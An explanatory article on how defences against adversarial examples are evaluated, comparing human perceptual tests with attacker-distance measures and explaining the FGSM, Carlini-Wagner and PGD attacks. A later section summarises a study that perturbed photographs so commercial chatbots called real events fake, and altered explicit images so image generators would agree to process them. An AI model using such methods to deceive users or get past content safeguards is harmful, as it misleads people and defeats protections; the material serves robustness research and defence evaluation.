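# Judging defences against adversarial examples: visible similarity, attacker distance and strong adaptive attacks

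## Adversarial examples, defences and what an evaluation measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though it is still close to an input the model classifies correctly. Most of the research concerns images. A neural network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that differs only by a faint, carefully chosen pattern of noise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported this effect in deep networks, and also reported that the same altered image could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

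Researchers have been proposing defences ever since, and other researchers have been breaking them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a methods guide by researchers who had built defences and others who had broken them, concluded that most proposed defences are quickly shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. How to tell whether a defence works has therefore become a research question itself. One method is to check whether a person would notice the changes in the altered images that still fool the defended model. Another is to measure how much further from the original the attacker has to move an image than before the defence was added. The two methods can disagree, and explaining why takes some vocabulary and a little mathematics.

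### The panda and the gibbon

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprint it. It shows a photograph of a panda on the left, the noise in the middle, and their sum on the right. The sum looks like the same photograph to a human, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classifies it as a gibbon. The noise changes no value in the image by more than .007, which is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, measured on GoogLeNet's number scale.

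Making the noise took one calculation. A network of this kind comes with a loss function, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the right answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for each pixel value, which way and how steeply the loss moves when that value rises a little. Goodfellow and colleagues threw away the steepness, kept the direction, and moved every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

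$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. They called this the fast gradient sign method.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" begins its explanation of why such a small change matters with a single unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so if the average size of a weight is 0.01, a change of 0.007 per value raises the total by almost 19. Random noise of the same size barely changes the total, because its contributions cancel on average. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper's hypothesis is that they are linear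 enough for the same thing to happen.

The attack on the panda image was untargeted. It raised the loss on "panda", and any wrong label would have done as well as "gibbon". In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, which is harder, and how much harder depends on the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured this on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Using the same network and attack each time, they needed an average change of 1.94 (in the L2 distance explained below) to reach whichever wrong digit was easiest for each image, 3.47 to reach a wrong digit picked at random, and 6.03 to reach the hardest one. Anyone comparing distances from two papers needs to check which of these each paper reports, especially when one proposes an attack and the other a defence. According to Tramèr,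 Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, people who publish attacks tend to run targeted ones and people who publish defences tend to test against untargeted ones, because each group picks the harder task for itself.

### Defences and the attackers they face

A defence is any change to a model or its surroundings meant to make adversarial examples harder to produce or easier to catch. In adversarial training, for instance, the defender generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. A detector is a defence meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One was a digit-recognition network with an eleventh label for adversarial examples.

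No defence can hold against an attacker who may do anything. An attacker who can replace the panda photograph with one of a gibbon will get the answer "gibbon", which is correct. A claim about a defence therefore needs a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. In the panda example, the attacker wanted any wrong label, knew everything about the network and could change each value by at most .007. This limit on changes is called the budget and is usually written ε. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to some limit, an attack that exceeds the limit may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

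A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, its parameters and the defence. A black-box attacker has none of this, though in some versions they can query the model and see its answers. Evaluators usually assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not vice versa.

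An evaluation can assume an attacker who knows everything and still test the defence with an attack that uses none of that knowledge. A non-adaptive attack, which older papers call "static" or "zero-knowledge", is built without regard to the defence in place. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is final and exploits how the defence works. The eleven-label detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made for the original, unprotected network. When they aimed the same attack at the protected network, so that it also had to avoid the eleventh label, the attack succeeded every time.

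### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose an image has three values, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker turns them into 0.23, 0.50 and 0.86. The changes are +0.03, 0 and −0.04.

The L0 distance is the number of values changed, here 2. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, here 0.04.

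The three distances can differ greatly on a real image. Changing all 268,203 values of the earlier colour image by .007, as in the panda example, gives an L∞ distance of .007, an L2 distance of about 3.6 and the largest possible L0 distance. Changing a single value from black to white gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. A reported distance is therefore meaningless unless the measure is named. Conventions for L0 also vary. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three colour values change, while some earlier work counts each colour value separately. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three distances, note that none is a perfect measure of what people perceive.

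### Looking for the smallest change that works

One form of attack chooses a wrong label t and looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network label it t, while keeping the image valid. The label constraint makes this optimisation problem hard to solve. The label changes abruptly, for example from panda to gibbon, and until then it doesn't show whether a search is getting closer.

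Szegedy and colleagues had already got round this by replacing the condition with a penalty that shrinks gradually. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 does the same with a better penalty, and it remains the usual reference point for L2 distance:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared distance. The second is a misclassification loss computed on the logits Z, the raw scores that the network gives each label before converting them into probabilities. If κ = 0 and the network scores panda 9, gibbon 4 and everything else lower, the loss with gibbon as the target is 5. The loss shrinks as changes to the image bring the two scores closer. It reaches 0 when gibbon's score equals panda's and stays at 0 if gibbon's rises further, so only the distance then matters.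 When κ is above zero, the attacker aims for gibbon to outscore every other label by a margin.

The number c sets how much misclassification counts against distance. Nobody knows the right value beforehand, so the attacker finds it by binary search. For each value of c, the attacker reduces the combined quantity in small steps; Carlini and Wagner allowed 10,000. If the network still classifies the image as a panda, c was too small because the distance term dominated and kept the image near the original, so the attacker raises c. If the network classifies it as a gibbon, the attack has worked, but a smaller change might also work, so the attacker lowers c. After twenty rounds, c is close to the smallest value that succeeds. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on digits, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always worked but found larger changes than necessary.

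Much of the paper is about implementation details that turn out to matter. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the misclassification loss and found a factor of three between the best and the worst. Some losses built on probabilities did badly because their slope is nearly flat around the original image (2⁻²⁰ on average) and steep near the adversarial example (2⁻¹), so no single value of c suits the whole search. They kept every pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Because a downhill search can stop at a minimum that is not the lowest, they also started from several random points near the original.

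### Doing the most damage within a budget

The other form of attack fixes the distance in advance and asks how wrong the network can get inside it. Its standard version is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. In essence it repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and pulls the image back whenever it strays over the limit:

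$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

The symbol α is the step size, L is the loss, and Π stands for the pulling back, or projection.

For the three-value image, an L∞ budget of 0.03 limits the values to 0.17–0.23, 0.47–0.53 and 0.87–0.93. The attack starts at a random point within those limits, such as 0.21, 0.49 and 0.90. Suppose the loss rises when the first and third values increase and the second decreases. With α = 0.01, the first step leads to 0.22, 0.48, 0.91 and the second to 0.23, 0.47, 0.92. A third step would give 0.24, 0.46, 0.93, but the first two values are out of bounds, so the projection resets them to 0.23 and 0.47. On a real network the gradient's signs change between steps, so the attack recomputes the gradient each time. When the loss stops rising, the evaluator checks the label and then usually starts again from another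 random point.

A network's robust accuracy at that budget is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly after these attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported 89% for their best digit network and 46% for their network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

A few restarts might not be enough. For a handful of test images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss, but conceded that such a search might miss isolated points where the loss is higher.

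### Two definitions of robustness, and why nobody can compute them

Each form of attack has a definition of robustness to go with it, and the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues gives both. The definition that matches the budget attack is the worst-case loss, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

In words: for each input x, look at every x' within distance ε, take the one on which the model f does worst, and average the results. If L simply counts errors, this is the error rate under the best possible attack, and robust accuracy is what remains. The definition that matches the smallest-change attack is the average minimum distance, for which some people prefer the median:

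$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in A_{x,y}} D(x, x')\Big]$$

A is the set of all inputs that count as adversarial for x. The quantity inside the brackets is the minimum adversarial distance, the true distance from x to its nearest adversarial example. The two definitions are related because an input withstands a budget exactly when its nearest adversarial example lies outside that budget.

The average in both formulas is easy to estimate from a few hundred sampled inputs. The maximum or minimum inside it is hard to compute because it ranges over every image within reach. An MNIST digit has 784 values. If each can go up one notch, go down one notch or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ candidates to check, a number with 375 digits. There are cleverer methods than checking every candidate, but the exact problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, so nobody expects a fast general algorithm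 for it. ReLU units are very common components that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for the L1 distance (the sum of the sizes of all changes), no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons, unless P = NP.

Evaluators therefore run attacks. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 2, the nearest one is at distance 2 or less, possibly much less. The distance an attack reports, called the measured distance, is thus an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance. This is as true of current attacks as of the 2016 one, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a study of attacks in combination, states the same inequality for every solver it uses. Likewise, an attack that fails within the budget does not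 show that every attack would fail, so the 46% on CIFAR-10 means "at most 46%". In both cases, a lower bound requires a proof.

On very small networks, researchers have compared the distance an attack finds with the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit-recognition network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and examined it with Reluplex, a program that either proves there is no adversarial example within a given distance or produces one. They ran it repeatedly over a narrowing range of distances to find the true minimum to within 0.001. For L∞ distance, Reluplex finished on 38 of 90 attempts. On those 38, the Carlini-Wagner attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038.

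That average gap is respectable for an attack. But the 38 runs that finished were cases with adversarial examples relatively close by (over all 90, the attack's average distance was 0.063), and some of the individual gaps were much larger than the average. In many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the best iterative attack found, because the search had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum, and extra random starts helped little. We can't infer the size of the gap on GoogLeNet from a network of this size.

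Proofs tend to underestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives exact minimum distances for some small digit-recognition networks, and the best bound from faster, approximate proof methods could be less than half the true L∞ value. Proof tools have been improving since, and they now have a yearly contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes entrants still competing on scalability and speed.

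### The two tests

The perceptual similarity test compares the adversarial examples that beat a defence with the original images. The defence passes if the attacker could succeed only by visibly spoiling the image. Researchers can judge this by eye, ask a panel of viewers, or use a perceptual metric such as SSIM or LPIPS, which is a computed score meant to predict how different two images look to people. Carlini and Wagner applied the test by eye in their 2017 study of detectors, printing the successful adversarial examples for each defence below the originals. They concluded that none of the defences had made the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 visually distinguishable from the originals. In the panda example, a defence fails this test if the attacker's successful image still looks like an untouched photograph of a panda, however much harder the attacker had to work to produce it.

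In the distance comparison, the evaluator attacks the model with and without the defence, averages the measured distances in each case, and reports the increase. The images' appearance plays no part in the calculation. For the eleven-label detector, the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%. For adversarial training on the tiny digit network, Carlini and colleagues could use proven minimum distances, and found an increase by a factor of 4.2 on the inputs they examined. For larger networks, both averages rely on measured distances, which are only upper bounds on the true minimum distances. The size of the error is unknown and may differ between the defended and undefended models.

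## The case for judging by what people can see

The distance comparison leaves out why threat models usually limit the attacker to small changes. Researchers assume, as Carlini and colleagues explain in their 2019 guide, that a small enough change does not alter the image's true class. If the altered picture still shows a panda, a model that classifies it as a gibbon is just as wrong at distance 3 as at distance 1.

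A defence might triple the L2 distance an attacker needs, from 1 to 3, on a colour image with 268,203 values, as before. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 3 is about 0.006 per value, or one and a half steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. Hardly anyone would notice that change, so the defence has done little except make the attack take more computing time. Carlini and Wagner criticised the CIFAR-10 detectors for this reason in 2017.

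The argument holds even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues also give a scientific reason for studying robustness, the gap between machines and people. A network can match people on ordinary photographs but do no better than random guessing on altered ones that people still recognise easily. Human eyesight is the obvious standard for a researcher who wants to close that gap.

### Three questions about one picture

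Saying that an altered image "still looks like the original" can mean that a person can't tell the two images apart, that the altered image doesn't look suspicious on its own, or that a person would still give it the original label.

The answers can differ for the same image. A stop sign with a clearly visible sticker is still a stop sign to any driver. A handwritten 3 that someone has closed up into an 8 looks ordinary, but its label has changed. An attack called ACA uses an image generator to redraw the whole picture. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes its output as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, yet viewers who saw them without the originals found them more convincing than the output of most other attacks in the study.

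If nobody can tell an altered image from an unremarkable original, the altered image keeps its label and doesn't look suspicious. The converse doesn't hold, because an image can keep its label and still be obviously doctored.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers in much the same way. Some would need an indistinguishable perturbation, one that a person could not detect by comparing the result with the starting image. Others need only preserve the content, so they can alter the image however crudely they like if it still shows the same thing. A third group needs a non-suspicious input. These attackers have no particular starting image to match, so they can make anything that passes for real.

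Researchers test whether people can tell two images apart by showing them both, and whether an image looks suspicious by showing it alone. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), participants saw an original and its altered copy side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged whether single images were "natural and realistic". They said yes to 77.3% of the images altered by projected gradient descent and 19.0% of those carrying an adversarial patch. Such percentages mean little without the rate for unaltered photographs, because people doubt some of those too.

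The question about labels is the easiest to ask. In an early test for *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people looked at original and altered digits and could still recognise the great majority of the altered ones. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that gives participants ten buttons for the ten classes and an eleventh marked "Cannot tell". Without the eleventh button, someone who sees only noise would have to guess, and one guess in ten would be right by chance and count as recognition.

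### From the author's eye to an experiment

The easiest way to test perceptual similarity is to print some adversarial images and look at them. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) prints two images that successfully attacked SHIELD, a defence based on image compression. Both have an L∞ distance of 16 out of 255. The change to a photograph of the Alps is easy to see, but the change to a photograph of a koala is not, even though the koala image has the larger L2 distance.

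Authors can judge clear cases by looking at the images, but they also choose which images to print. Fazlija and colleagues found that some attacks produced stronger odd colours in their own large sample than in the pictures published with those attacks, and suggested selective choice of examples as one possible reason.

A perceptual metric can score thousands of images, but someone has to decide which score counts as visible. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) sets this cut-off by showing observers an original image together with a distorted version and asking them to pick the distorted one. The researchers fit a curve to the share of correct answers as distortion grows and set the threshold at 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. People still pick out an image just below that threshold nearly 75% of the time, so it isn't invisible.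 The method also assumes that the metric ranks changes as people do, and Fazlija and colleagues found no metric that did so reliably for the attacks they studied.

The remaining option is a controlled experiment with enough people and images to support a statistical conclusion.

### Fifty-nine out of a hundred

Suppose a viewer sees 100 pairs, each an original and its altered copy in random order, and must say every time which one is altered. Someone who can't see any difference will be right about 50 times. The probability that pure guessing yields at least k correct answers is

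$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^{100}$$

This is 6.7% for k = 58 and 4.4% for k = 59, so under the usual 5% rule the evaluator can reject guessing only if the viewer gives at least 59 correct answers. The test is one-sided because only scores above chance count as seeing something.

Suppose the viewer gets 56 right. The evaluator can't reject guessing, but this doesn't show that the images are indistinguishable. A viewer who notices the change in one pair out of five and guesses at the rest will be right 60% of the time on average, but will score below 59 in about 38% of such experiments.

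To support a claim that a change is invisible, the evaluator has to choose a success rate that would be too high, say 60%, and check whether the result rules it out. With 100 pairs, the viewer must get 51 or fewer right to rule out 60%. If the viewer gets 56 right, the evaluator can't conclude either that the change is visible or that it is invisible. A viewer who can't see the change will score 51 or fewer only 62% of the time, so 100 pairs are too few for this purpose.

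A user-study score near chance is compatible with changes being indistinguishable but doesn't establish that they are, though published studies do draw that conclusion. In a user study for *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), participants choosing among three possible answers were right 35% of the time at a budget of 4/255, where guessing gives 33%. The paper concludes that the changes are "visually indistinguishable in practice".

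Large samples produce the opposite problem, because they can reveal differences that people rarely notice. In the two-second study of image pairs, 93 people gave 2,740 answers and chose the original about 1,452 times. If the answers were independent, 1,414 correct choices would be enough to reject guessing, so the changes were detectable. But people would reach the same 53% success rate if they noticed something in about 6% of pairs and guessed on the rest, so the paper's description of the pairs as "almost indistinguishable" seems fair.

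Fazlija and colleagues built the reversed test into SCOOTER, a protocol for online studies. Participants must pass a colour-blindness check, since many of the attacks alter colours, and then spot the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. They next rate 50 real and 50 adversarial images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks mixed in. The starting assumption is that the average ratings of real and adversarial images differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule that out.

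In the main study, 346 people rated the output of six attacks, and all six failed the equivalence test. Failing such a test normally means only that equivalence is unproven. Here, though, the real images scored between 1.1 and 2.7 points higher than the adversarial ones, which leaves little doubt that people saw a difference. One of the six attacks was cAdv, which recolours parts of an image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced cAdv and reported that people who saw pairs of images for three seconds chose the cAdv image as the realistic one 47.6% of the time. In the SCOOTER study, cAdv images averaged −1.67, against 0.92 for real ones.

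The viewing conditions differed, but so did the model under attack. Fazlija and colleagues used an adversarially trained network, which may have forced cAdv to make bigger changes. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also reports that visible artefacts appear when attackers want reliable results against robust networks. Under the perceptual similarity test, forcing visible changes counts in a defence's favour, but only against the attacks already tried.

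### Viewing time, image size and screen

Two or three seconds is short compared with the 100 seconds per image that participants had in *SSTA* (2023), where they could also see the original alongside and zoom in as far as they liked. A change that people miss under these conditions is much harder to see than one they miss at a glance. Very short viewing times can even affect which label people choose. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who had to choose quickly between two wrong labels leaned towards the one the attacker had targeted.

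The size of an image also affects whether people notice a change. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, the size of a small icon on a modern screen. The test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* enlarges every image to 256 by 256 by repeating pixels, so that smoothing doesn't hide or soften the change. The screen and its distance from the eye matter too, and vision scientists control both. For *Resolution limit of the eye* (2024), observers sat in a dark room, initially 190 cm from the display, and said which of two successive intervals contained a pattern. Online studies can't control viewing conditions in this way. Fazlija and colleagues excluded participants who weren't using desktop computers, but screen resolution still varied.

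Because experimenters choose so much of the setup, detection rates from different studies are hard to compare. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people looked at single bird photographs, 224 pixels square, and said whether each had been altered. They did poorly at the smallest budgets but spotted over 80% of the altered images at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants flagged only 27.4% of altered images at the same budget, and 42% at twice that budget. The two studies used different attacks and images, and a flagging rate also depends on how readily people call an image altered. Someone who calls 40% of all images altered will flag 40% of the altered ones without seeing any of the changes. Making people choose the altered image from a pair largely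 avoids this problem.

Instructions can also decide the outcome. In another part of the 2026 study, participants saw 40 adversarial images, ten from each of four attacks, but were told that exactly half were altered, and they picked 20. The average flagging rate therefore had to be 50%. The reported rates, from 84% for the most visible attack to about 30% for the two least visible, rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them.

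Critics can fairly call the test subjective when it consists of an author looking at a figure, but another team can repeat a SCOOTER study with new participants for about £215. The evaluator still has to choose the viewing time, the image size and the margin that counts as negligible, but can state those choices in advance.

### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more damaging objection. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example.

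Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept cropping or an added border as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A banned visitor trying to get past a face-recognition camera while a guard watches needs a disguise that looks like a real face, but not necessarily the visitor's own. Subtlety would often help, for example by delaying discovery, but the attacker could manage without it.

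Gilmer and colleagues also attacked a well-regarded defence, Mądry and colleagues' digit network. Within its L∞ budget, the network kept 89% robust accuracy and had at that point withstood many attempts to break it. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright part of the digit. The resulting images are obviously doctored but still easy to read, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a random line across the image and found an error within six tries half the time.

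An evaluator who checks only whether people can tell the images apart will find the defence unharmed by these attacks. That evaluator will miss that the defence fails completely when judged by whether people would still give the images the same label.

The objection applies more to passing the perceptual similarity test than to failing it. A failure matters whatever the attacker wants, because if an attacker can beat a defence with a change nobody sees, an attacker who is free to make visible changes can beat it too. Carlini and colleagues make nearly the same point about distance limits, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. But a defence that passes may still not protect anyone, because the attackers in Gilmer and colleagues' examples would make a visible change.

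### When the attacker needs a viewer's trust

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of setting that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find. Many people now ask a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine or a product is worth buying. If an attacker has altered the image so that the model identifies it as something else, the user sees an ordinary picture but gets a confident answer about a different one. Visible tampering might make the user distrust the answer, so Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it misleads the model and the image looks ordinary to an observer.

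The researchers couldn't see inside the commercial models, so they used projected gradient descent on several public CLIP models, which convert pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, and hoped the attack would carry over to the commercial ones. With a budget of 8/255, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, to move each image's numbers towards those for the words "fake news". They then asked six models whether the events were real. Over five runs per image, the share of answers calling the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

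It is less certain whether users would notice the changes. Zhang and colleagues judged visibility by eye and concede that their attacks are "not fully imperceptible", especially on high-resolution images. When they tried to pass off one celebrity as another, a budget of 4/255 almost never produced the chosen name. Attacks on photographs of medicine boxes needed 32/255, probably because the models can read the printing. In the bird study, people caught most altered images at 8/255, but they had seen examples and were looking for tampering, unlike someone scrolling through social media. Zhang and colleagues add that misinformation can spread even if some users notice. The relevant experiment would show the images one at a time to people who have no reason to suspect them.

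Some of their other attacks don't need to be hidden from people. They altered explicit photographs so that image generators would agree to turn them into cartoons. The person making the request knew about the alteration, and the attack was useful only if the explicit content stayed recognisable. This is the same kind of situation as Gilmer and colleagues' pay-per-view case.

### A verdict without degrees

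Even where invisibility is the right standard, a pass-or-fail verdict can hide progress. Suppose attackers need changes of 0.5/255 to beat an undefended model, 1/255 to beat one defence and 2/255 to beat another. If people can't see any of these changes, both defences fail, and the verdict doesn't show that the second is better.

Evaluators can soften this by reporting how often people detect the successful attacks. In the bird study, detection was poor at the smallest budgets, but people detected a majority of attacks at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, so a defence that pushed attackers from 4/255 to 8/255 would get some credit. When changes are too small for people to notice, detection stays at chance, so a defence could double or quadruple the attacker's distance within that range without affecting the results of any experiment with human viewers.

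## The case for judging by the distance an attacker needs

When defences are judged by attacker distance, any increase in the change an attacker must make counts in a defence's favour, even if people can't see the increase. Anyone choosing between two defences or trying to improve on them needs to know about such increases.

Distances are also easy to reproduce, because measuring them doesn't require recruiting viewers or controlling how they see the images. Another team with the same network, images and attack code should get the same distances, apart from small differences due to random starting points.

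The comparison with an undefended network matters because some images are hard to attack even without a defence. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of 2.05 to fool their undefended digit network, but only 0.169 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Altered digits are therefore more likely to look altered, with or without a defence. An evaluator who looks only at the images that beat a defended digit network may credit the defence with distortion that was also needed to fool the undefended one.

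For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a person would notice a change to the input. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks are also a way to look for rare accidental failures. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a tester who tries a million of them has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker looks for the failure directly. If no possible attack within some distance succeeds, then no random disturbance of that size can cause an error either, so an engineer will want to know that distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of defended image classifiers, also lists uses outside security for networks that withstand small changes. One is transfer learning, where a network trained for one task serves as the starting point for another.

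### Running the comparison

The evaluator needs two networks with the same architecture and training data that differ only in the defence. The test images should be a random sample, chosen before anyone has seen attack results, and the evaluator should use the same images for both networks. The attacker's goal must also be the same. In a targeted attack, that includes the wrong label chosen for each image, since the hardest label can require three times the distance of the easiest. The evaluator must use the same measure for both distances and apply it at the same point, normally to the image as the attacker submits it, before the defence compresses or resizes anything.

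Both networks should also face the same attack effort, though the code may differ because the evaluator may have to adapt the attack to the defence. The evaluator then records the smallest distance at which any of the attacks succeeded for each image.

Cornelius and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on two versions of SHIELD, the compression-based defence, though they measured the attack's success at a fixed budget instead of the distance an attacker needs. SHIELD takes a vote among four networks, each trained on images compressed to a different quality. In the original version, all four started as copies of one trained network. For the second version, Cornelius and colleagues trained four networks from scratch. They attacked both versions with full knowledge of the defence, using 1,000 images, 20 steps of projected gradient descent and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The attack produced the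 wrong label they had chosen for 64.3% of images on the original version and 48.9% on the new one.

The original version gave the correct label for only 17 of the 1,000 altered images, but the comparison suggests that training the networks separately makes a targeted attack harder, which is useful to know when building the next defence. However, the two versions may have had different targets for the same image, because the target was whichever label the version under attack rated least likely.

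### From distances to robust accuracy

Success at a fixed budget and distance are closely related. Suppose there are n test images, and let dᵢ be the minimum adversarial distance of image i. If the network already gets the image wrong, dᵢ is 0, because the attacker has nothing to do. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then the share of images whose distance is greater than ε:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\}$$

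At a budget of zero, the curve gives the network's ordinary accuracy, usually called clean accuracy. As the budget grows, the curve falls by 1/n each time the budget reaches the distance an attacker needs for another image, and otherwise stays level.

The mean distance is the area under this curve:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

For a single image, the curve is 1 until the budget reaches dᵢ and 0 from then on, so the area under it is dᵢ. Averaging these areas over all n images gives R, which therefore equals the mean distance. The median distance is the budget at which the average curve drops below one half.

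Measured distances can be too large but never too small, so the curve evaluators draw lies on or above the true one, and the area under their curve is at least the true mean distance.

An attack that looks for the smallest change gives the whole curve in one run, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances. Attacks that work within a budget give one point per run. For these attacks, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for each image, which lowers the budget after a success and raises it after a failure.

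### Five images

Suppose an undefended network and a defended one both classify the same five images correctly. An evaluator attacks each image on both networks and finds the true minimum L2 distance to an adversarial example.

| Network | Distances | Mean | Median | Robust accuracy at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1/5 |
| Defended | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2/5 |

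The mean has tripled, the median hasn't moved, and robust accuracy at 0.25 has doubled. All three numbers are correct.

The area under the defended curve shows where the tripling comes from. All five images survive budgets below 0.1, which contributes 0.1 to the area. Three survive between 0.1 and 0.2, which adds 0.06, and two survive between 0.2 and 0.3, which adds 0.04. Only the last image survives between 0.3 and 2.3, but that range is long enough to add 0.4, two thirds of the total. The last image accounts for 95% of the increase in the mean over the undefended network.

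The claim that the defence triples the attacker's distance is thus fair for the mean but poorly describes what happened to most of the images. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will pick one of the first two, and the defence won't hinder them at all. Carlini and colleagues accept either the mean or the median as a single summary, but consider it most useful to plot the whole curve. When results are this uneven, a reader needs at least the mean and the median.

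### Failed attacks and misclassified images

The attack on the defended network might never find the adversarial example at distance 2.3. If the evaluator then drops that image and averages the other four, the defended mean is 0.175, below the undefended mean of 0.2. The defence appears to have done harm because the average leaves out the image it protected best.

The error can also make the average too high. If the attack had failed on the two easiest images instead, perhaps because the defence interfered with its search, the mean of the remaining three would have been 0.93. Readers therefore can't interpret an average over successes alone without knowing how many attacks failed and on which images.

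Carlini and colleagues propose removing the limit on distance. Any attack should then succeed eventually, if only by turning the image into a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails is faulty. They also give two limits for identifying impossible claims. An L∞ distance of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey, so at that distance no network can do better than guessing. For MNIST digits, the median L2 distance to the most similar digit with a different label is below 9, so no defence can truthfully claim that attackers need a median distance above that.

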